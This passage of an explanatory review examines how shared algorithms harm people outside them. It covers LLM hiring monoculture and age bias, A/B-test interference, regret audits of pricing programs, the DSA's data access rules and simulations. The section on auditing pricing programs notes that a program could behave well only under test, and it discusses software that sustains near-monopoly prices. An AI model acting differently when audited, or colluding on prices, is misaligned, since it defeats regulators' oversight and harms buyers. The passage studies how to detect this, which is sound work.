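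Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds a bonus to each venue's score and shrinks that bonus as the venue gets more visitors. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 15%, the remedy cut the share of unvisited venues in Boston by 54 to 75%, depending on the program. Segregation fell with three of the four programs. They tested a version tailored to each person's past taste for unpopular places on two programs. It achieved much less, because most people had visited few such places.

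### Two employers with the same algorithm

Employers can also crowd toward the same candidates when they use the same hiring software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that two employers can each gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet together make worse hires than if neither had used it. They compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer.

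In an example simpler than theirs, one applicant is exceptional and the others are equally ordinary. Two employers hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A human recruiter mistakenly ranks the exceptional applicant last 20% of the time. The algorithm does so only 10% of the time, but it gives both employers the same ranking. Recruiters err independently of each other and of the algorithm. The table shows the chance of hiring her (own calculation).

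| | First employer | Second employer | Either of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

An employer that switches from a recruiter to the algorithm raises its chance of hiring the exceptional applicant from 48% to 54% if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 44% to 45% if its rival uses the algorithm. Each employer therefore switches whatever the other does, and both end up with a 45% chance instead of 48%. Two recruiters both miss her only 4% of the time, but a single mistake by the shared algorithm hides her from both employers.

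Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result under two conditions. One is that an employer hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. The other concerns two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ. Write π₁ and π₂ for the value of the applicants in first and second place in π, and σ₁ for the applicant at the top of σ. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

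When the two rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice is still worth more on average than its second choice. In the example, the top choice is then the exceptional applicant half of the time, and the second choice never is. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

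This does not make every shared algorithm harmful. In the example, both employers adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it overlooks the exceptional applicant between 4% and about 11% of the time. Below 4%, it does better than two recruiters, and above about 11%, only one employer would adopt it. The loss also depends on the recruiters making different mistakes. If the second recruiter overlooked half of the exceptional applicants whom the first had overlooked, instead of a fifth, together they would miss 10% of all exceptional applicants, the same as the algorithm (own calculation).

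In some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, the loss is small. With three employers and four applicants, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

Later theory mostly supports the view that the average loss is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss for a hiring market with advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that can choose whether to share a technology. It adds that a shared score need not discard information, since firms could share the average of their separate estimates. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms with the same ranking do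 much better if they take each other's choices into account instead of all interviewing the top applicants.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

Even when the average loss is modest, the loss can be severe for a person whom every employer turns down. She is less protected than one might expect when employers use different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

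The researchers then simulated employers that use such models to rank 60 real CVs and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if all had used the same model for the same job (own calculation). Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

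Interviews don't always lead to jobs, however. When Kim and colleagues let 30 employers hire one person each, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model. The favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Applicants with few offers could do little to improve their chances, because applying for 30 jobs instead of one only about doubled their likelihood of finding work, whereas it multiplied it by about seven when employers ranked applicants at random.

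Employers made the worst hires with a single model chosen at random and the best when each used one of the latest models, even though the latest models agreed with each other more than a random selection did. Their better judgement outweighed the loss of diversity, so telling employers to use different models could make hiring worse if some of the models are poor.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They gave ten fairly small, openly available models a vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked which one to interview. For each model, they compared the version trained only to predict text with the finished version, which was trained further to make it useful. The finished models were better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job, but the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose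 from 5.6% to 17.3%.

Among the finished models, that share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. Age accounted for most of the difference. Further training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Employers want models to agree about skills, but when models share a bias against age, older applicants face it at one employer after another. Before employers used software, an applicant who met discrimination at one could hope that the next would judge differently.

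### Recommenders that widen choice

Field evidence does not always match the simulations. Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse of the New York pattern. Each listener's choices became less varied, while listeners as a group played a wider range of music. A recommender closely fitted to one person's taste can suggest an obscure musician who would never appear on a bestseller list. But listeners do not compete for songs, so the experiment provides little evidence about crowding at restaurants or for vacancies.

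Small suppliers may gain in cities as well. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* simulates what would happen if people widely relied on language models for restaurant advice. In the simulation, visits and revenue move from chains and fast food to independent and full-service restaurants. But the models recommend some venues more than others, and an independent restaurant that they don't recommend could lose customers to one that they do.

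Platforms can also help suppliers who are doing badly. Mauro and colleagues describe research on ride-hailing in New York by Bokányi and Hannák, who found that offering rides first to low-earning drivers, instead of to the nearest car, would raise drivers' earnings and make them more equal. Passengers would presumably wait a little longer for a car from farther away.

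## How the harm is measured and detected

A ride-hailing company that wanted to try out such a rule would normally run an A/B test. It would give priority to some low-earning drivers, chosen at random, and compare their earnings with those of other low earners. But rides given to the drivers with priority are no longer available to the others, who would probably earn less as a result. The company would then count their loss as part of the rule's benefit.

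The two-route town shows how large this error can be. At first, all thousand drivers average 15.16 minutes. If a random tenth of them hand their cars over to a selfish fleet, these treated drivers average 14.32 minutes and the untreated ones 15.39. An A/B test would show a saving of 1.07 minutes, but the treated drivers gain only 0.84. The other 0.23 is time the untreated drivers lose. The average trip in the town becomes 0.12 minutes longer (own calculation).

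The test goes wrong because the untreated drivers use the same roads as the fleet, so their trips no longer show what traffic would have been like without the fleet. Statisticians call it interference when treating some people changes the outcomes of people who were not treated. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, separate three quantities an experimenter might want to know. T(p) is the average outcome of treated people when a share p of everyone is treated, and C(p) is the average outcome of untreated people at that share.

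- A/B result: T(p) − C(p)
- spillover onto the untreated: C(p) − C(0)
- total effect of treating everyone: T(1) − C(0)

In the town, the fleet's A/B result is −1.07 minutes, its spillover is +0.23 minutes and its total effect is −0.34 minutes. With 100 users, a navigation app that shows them the faster road has the same A/B result, because it also sends all of them along A. But the app's total effect is +1.25 minutes (own calculation). An A/B test on a tenth of the drivers therefore can't distinguish a program that would speed up the town's traffic from one that would slow it down.

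A larger test can mislead in the other direction. With half the drivers in the fleet, treated drivers average 15.25 minutes and untreated ones 14.75, so the fleet appears to add half a minute to its customers' trips. But the average trip in the town is ten seconds shorter than before (own calculation).

Spang and colleagues found the same problem on the internet. In their laboratory, ten applications shared one link. An application that opened two connections got twice the data rate of those that opened one, however many others also opened two. When all ten opened two, none was faster than before, and the share of data that had to be resent tripled. A company that relied on A/B tests would have adopted the second connection.

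Interference can also hide a benefit. During the pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos to relieve congested networks. Researchers tested the cap on two similar links to an internet provider, capping 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. The A/B test within each link found that data reached capped sessions about 5% more slowly than uncapped ones, which suggested that the cap had made congestion slightly worse. Comparing the two links showed that the cap had raised speeds by 12% for capped sessions and by 16% for the uncapped sessions beside them. The mostly capped link filled up later in the evening, which helped everyone on it. This evidence comes from one pair of links, because Netflix had no other pair among its thousands that was similar and congested enough.

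### Randomising whole places

If people in the same place affect one another, researchers can randomise places instead of people. They can also vary the share of people treated in each place. In towns like the one above, the spillover would be the difference between untreated drivers' times where no one uses the fleet (15.16 minutes) and where a tenth of drivers do (15.39 minutes).

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers to assign to the programme (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), and then randomly chose the individuals. After eight months, those assigned to it were more likely than the others to have a stable job. But the gain faded, and part of it came at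 the expense of job seekers outside the programme, particularly where jobs were scarce. In their 2012 working paper, Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. Comparing only people within the same city, as an ordinary experiment does, would have made the programme look successful.

The design assumes that the effects stay within each place. If commuters from a town without a fleet drive through one that has it, the comparison understates the harm. The design also needs many places. Suppose average trip times in similar towns vary with a standard deviation of one minute for unrelated reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.23 minutes, a study would need about 300 towns with a fleet and 300 without (own calculation). Data on each town's traffic before the experiment would reduce this number, but few companies operate in hundreds of separate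 towns.

Customers in an online marketplace choose from the same listings, so when a treated customer books a flat, fewer are left for the control group, as *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains. According to *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020), Blake and Coey found that ignoring such effects made an email campaign on eBay look about twice as effective as it was.

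*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) grouped Airbnb listings that people tended to view in the same search, and used these groups in place of towns. The treatment raised the fee for guests of long-standing hosts, while the control group's fee went down. The researchers assigned each listing separately to treatment or control in a quarter of the groups, and assigned whole groups in the rest.

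If a guest avoids the higher fee by booking the flat next door, the treated flat loses a booking and the untreated one gains it. The test then measures a difference of two bookings, although Airbnb has lost none. Holtz and colleagues estimate that interference caused about a third of the drop in bookings measured when listings were assigned separately. They consider this a lower bound because guests can also switch between groups. In a second experiment, on price suggestions to hosts, the estimated interference was larger, but the data were too imprecise to rule out chance.

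A platform can sometimes avoid most of the error by choosing whom to randomise. Johari and Li (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, show that the right choice depends on which side of the market is scarce, which can change with the season. If there are many flats and few customers, customers hardly compete, so randomising them gives the right answer. If flats are scarce, the platform should randomise flats. In between, both designs are biased, and randomising both sides at once can reduce the error.

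### Comparing periods

Another way to avoid mixing treated and untreated people is to switch a system on and off for everyone, as Google did in its trial in ten cities. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) notes that this helps to account for the congestion users cause each other.

This design assumes that one period doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful when people learn. If the fleet in the two-route town ran only on alternate days, the other drivers could not adapt to it. They would lose 20 to 25 seconds on fleet days compared with the days between, rather than the 14 seconds they lose once they have adjusted (own calculation). Longer periods give people time to adapt but leave fewer periods to compare. Some harm also develops too slowly for this design to detect. At German petrol stations, margins began to rise only about a year after competitors had adopted pricing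 software, so a test that switched the software on and off every week would probably have missed the increase.

When researchers can't randomise, they compare places that adopted a system at different times, as in the studies of those petrol stations and of automated trading in New York. They take the change in places that have adopted the system and subtract the change in places that have not yet adopted it. The result is correct if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

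Small departures from this assumption can matter. Suppose the two-route town grows by 5% in the year the fleet arrives, which alone adds 36 seconds to the average trip. A comparison town that also grows by 5% cancels this out. If the comparison town grows by only 3%, the estimate is about 15 seconds too high, which is as much as the fleet's whole effect on other drivers (own calculation). This error would not be surprising, because operators may well launch first in fast-growing towns.

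### Regret on the road

Researchers can also look for problems without an experiment by measuring regret, which is the difference between the result of a person's choice and the best result available.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, estimated the regret of students travelling to school in Singapore. Their data cover 15,875 students, whose sensors logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. The researchers grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes, and travelled to the same school by the same type of transport. A student's regret is the difference between her travel time and the fastest in her group. Among students who were not the fastest in their group, the mean regret was about 6 minutes and the median was 4 minutes 40 seconds. The average trip took about 29 minutes.

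Some of this regret is probably bad luck. In about half of the groups that the researchers could follow over several days, the same student was always the fastest. If most of these groups were pairs observed on two days, chance alone would produce that result. The measure also leaves out faster routes that nobody in the group took, and it counts a slower trip as a mistake even if the student chose it to travel with a friend.

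The bigger problem with using regret to detect harm is that it ignores the delay people cause each other. In the two-route town, mean regret (own calculation) is 2.7 minutes at the system optimum, 1.2 when people choose imperfectly, and zero at the user equilibrium, where traffic is slowest. *Measuring Regret in Routing* (Cabannes, Bayen and others, 2018), cited in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021), applies regret to the growing use of navigation apps. If such an app spread to everyone in the town, it would eliminate regret but slow traffic down.

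Monnot and colleagues also compared recorded trip times with how long the same trips would have taken in light traffic. The ratio was 1.34 overall and 1.86 for trips by car. This ratio can reveal congestion that the price of anarchy misses. If 2,600 drivers cross the two-route town, selfish choices add only 0.5% to total travel time, because even the best plan leaves both roads jammed. But a trip takes 46.5 minutes, compared with 5 on an empty road A (own calculation). The ratio doesn't measure how much of the delay is due to software.

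### Regret as a test for pricing programs

In pricing, low regret is a better sign, because sellers that keep undercutting each other bring prices down. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators require it. Their audit takes each price a program has charged and asks whether another price would have earned more in those same periods. A rule s assigns a replacement s(p) to every price p, and the seller's calibrated regret is the largest average gain that any such rule would have brought:

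average over all periods of [(s(p) − c) × x(s(p)) − (p − c) × x(p)]

c is the cost of the product, and x(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p in that period if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. In the model market with two sellers, suppose both charge 1.77 and earn about 32 each. Either could have earned about 35 by charging 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.77. Each therefore has a regret of about 3 per period and fails a strict audit. At the competitive price of 1.47, regret is zero (own calculation).

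The audit does not need to settle whether high prices come from collusion or from poor learning, so a program that has merely failed to learn can also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a seller could switch to one of the good programs that already exist and pass.

A seller that passes the audit may still be overcharging. The regulator usually knows only a range for the seller's costs, and the seller passes if its prices would make sense for any cost in that range. The product in the model market costs 1 to make. If it cost about 1.34, a seller's best reply to a rival charging 1.77 would be to charge 1.77 too (own calculation). Two sellers charging 1.77 therefore both pass if the regulator considers costs of up to 1.40 plausible. In simulations with Q-learning programs, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that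 the audit caught the programs' high prices when the permitted range of costs was narrow and accurate, but not when it extended far above the true cost. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore claim only that the audit shows "plausible non-collusion".

One seller's pass is also weak evidence about the market as a whole. In the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, prices can end up near the monopoly level even if the first seller's program meets this strict standard. The guarantee of competitive prices holds only if every seller passes.

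The audit may also fail an unexpected party. In the earlier example of a slow and a fast seller, the fast seller's program has no regret because it always picks the best reply. The slow seller has a regret of about 1.7 per period (own calculation), because the audit treats the rival's price as fixed and does not account for how the rival would react to a price cut. The audit would therefore detect these high prices by failing the slow seller.

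Another difficulty is the amount of data. A regulator can't observe what a seller would have sold at prices it never charged, so the original audit requires a program to try every price now and then. The refined version drops this requirement, but assumes the worst about prices the program has avoided. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives the number of periods that is enough for a reliable test, up to a constant factor:

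(k × p̄ / (α × r))² × log(k/δ)

The program chooses among k possible prices, the highest of which is p̄, and charges each with a probability of at least α. The audit should pass sellers with a regret of at most r and fail those with more than 2r, with an error probability of δ. With 15 prices up to 2, an α of 1% and an r of 0.05, the squared part of the data requirement alone is 3.6 billion periods (own calculation). This is the worst case, and real audits may need far less data. But halving r or α quadruples the requirement, so a seller that changes its price once a day may never produce enough data.

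Regulators could instead run a seller's program in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. Hartline, Long and Zhang object that tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations a program may meet, and that a program could behave well only under test, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes recording the finished programs' responses to every combination of past prices and drawing a network that shows which combination leads to which. A scheme of punishment and reward gives this network a recognisable shape, such as many paths passing through the same point on their way back to high prices. In tests with Q-learning programs, two measures of this shape were strongly correlated with the profit index Δ. The draft is preliminary, and a program that keeps learning after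 the audit may change its responses.

### Audits from outside

Most of these methods need the company's cooperation. Pappalardo and colleagues note that platforms routinely run controlled studies of their recommenders but restrict outside researchers' access to the results.

One way around this is to use test accounts. A researcher can create two accounts that differ only in their stated age, for example, and compare the job advertisements each receives, or request the same trip from several navigation services, as Cornacchia and colleagues did. Test accounts give the researcher good control over what differs, and they need no volunteers. But they show only what the software offers, not whether anyone arrives late or pays too much as a result. The platform may also recognise a test account and treat it differently.

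Real users can also donate their data, either by installing a browser extension that records their feed, as in some of the experiments on X, or by using their right under EU data protection law to obtain a copy of their records. This shows what people actually saw, but volunteers may differ from other users. A more basic problem for measuring harm to outsiders is that donated data cover only users. Trips donated by users of a navigation app, for example, leave out the other drivers on the same roads.

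Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for internal data that they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The detailed rules list A/B test results as an example of such data.

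So far, the act has led mostly to disputes over public data. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access this data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers could not request internal data under the act until 29 October 2025, so they have had little time to complete studies with it.

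Google Maps, Amazon and Booking.com are all large enough to fall under the act. But the systemic risks it lists include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health, and a regulator might not count a longer commute among them. Robotaxi fleets and rent-setting software are not online platforms under the act. Article 40 also gives researchers data but no control over the ranking, so a researcher who suspects interference can't use it to switch the system off in half the towns.

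### Testing in a simulator

A simulation can show what happens when everyone uses a system, without delaying real travelers. Researchers can also simulate the same morning with and without the fleet, a comparison that real experiments lack. Pappalardo and colleagues add that others can repeat a simulation from the same starting point, but that simulations rest on strong assumptions and rarely reveal unexpected effects.

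Whether a fleet looks harmful can depend on these assumptions. In the two-route town, a selfish fleet of 100 hurts the other drivers if the spread in human choices is 5 minutes, but not if it is 1 minute. An operator could run either simulation in good faith, so a regulator should ask for results across the range of plausible spreads and for the observations that justify that range.

Using a substitute for commercial software is another source of error. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes suggested by different navigation services overlapped by 68 to 97%, but overlapped much less with routes generated by SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. A study that used SUMO's routes to represent Google Maps would therefore put simulated cars on the wrong streets.

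A simulation is better at disproving a claim that a system is always safe than at predicting how much harm it will cause. If outsiders lose in even one realistic setting, that is enough to justify a trial in a few towns before a wider launch. If no simulation shows a loss, the operator still has to check whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

### What averages and inequality measures hide

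The table compares the main measures. None of them settles which baseline is the right one for a claim of harm.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B result | Do treated people do better than untreated people beside them? | Outcomes of both groups | Losses of the untreated, which it counts as benefits |
| Spillover | Do untreated people lose on average? | Outcomes in places with and without the system | Groups that lose while others gain |
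| Total effect | What happens if everyone uses it? | Places or periods with everyone treated and with no one treated | Who gains and who loses |
| Regret in traffic | Could people have arrived sooner by choosing differently? | Trips of comparable people | Delay that people cause to others |
| Calibrated regret | Are a seller's prices good replies to the market? | Prices, sales and a range for costs | Overstated costs and ignored information |
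| Price of anarchy | How much time do selfish choices waste? | Trips and travel-time formulas for the whole network | Congestion that even the best plan would leave |
| Profit index Δ | How close are profits to monopoly? | Costs, demand and prices | The size of the buyers' loss |
| Equity gap | How unequal are travel times on one day? | All drivers' travel times | Whether anyone is worse off than before |

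Even a well-designed study of spillovers can miss a harmed group. In the earlier example of a fleet of 500 where 100 of the other drivers can reach only road B, those 100 lose 1.2 minutes compared with the user equilibrium. The remaining 400 outsiders gain so much that the average outsider saves 1.7 minutes (own calculation). To find the loss, a researcher would have to suspect in advance that it matters which roads drivers can reach, and group them accordingly. Searching through many groups afterwards can create false alarms. If a researcher tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold and none was affected, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have been (own calculation).

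A measure of inequality has the opposite weakness, because it can get worse when everybody gains. Suppose the town is at the user equilibrium, all drivers can use both roads, and a fleet of 500 forms whose operator rotates its members between them. Over a few weeks, members and outsiders all save time, but the standard deviation of drivers' average times rises from zero to about 0.6 minutes (own calculation). *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their study, similarly describes gains for all drivers that come with reduced equity. That description is accurate, but banning the fleet to restore equality would make everyone's trip longer.

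Even the whole distribution of travel times can hide the harm. If a fleet lengthened trips from one district by five minutes and shortened trips from another district of the same size by five minutes, so that the two districts swapped travel times, the distribution would not change. Half of the drivers would be worse off, and only a study that followed the same people from before the fleet arrived would identify them.
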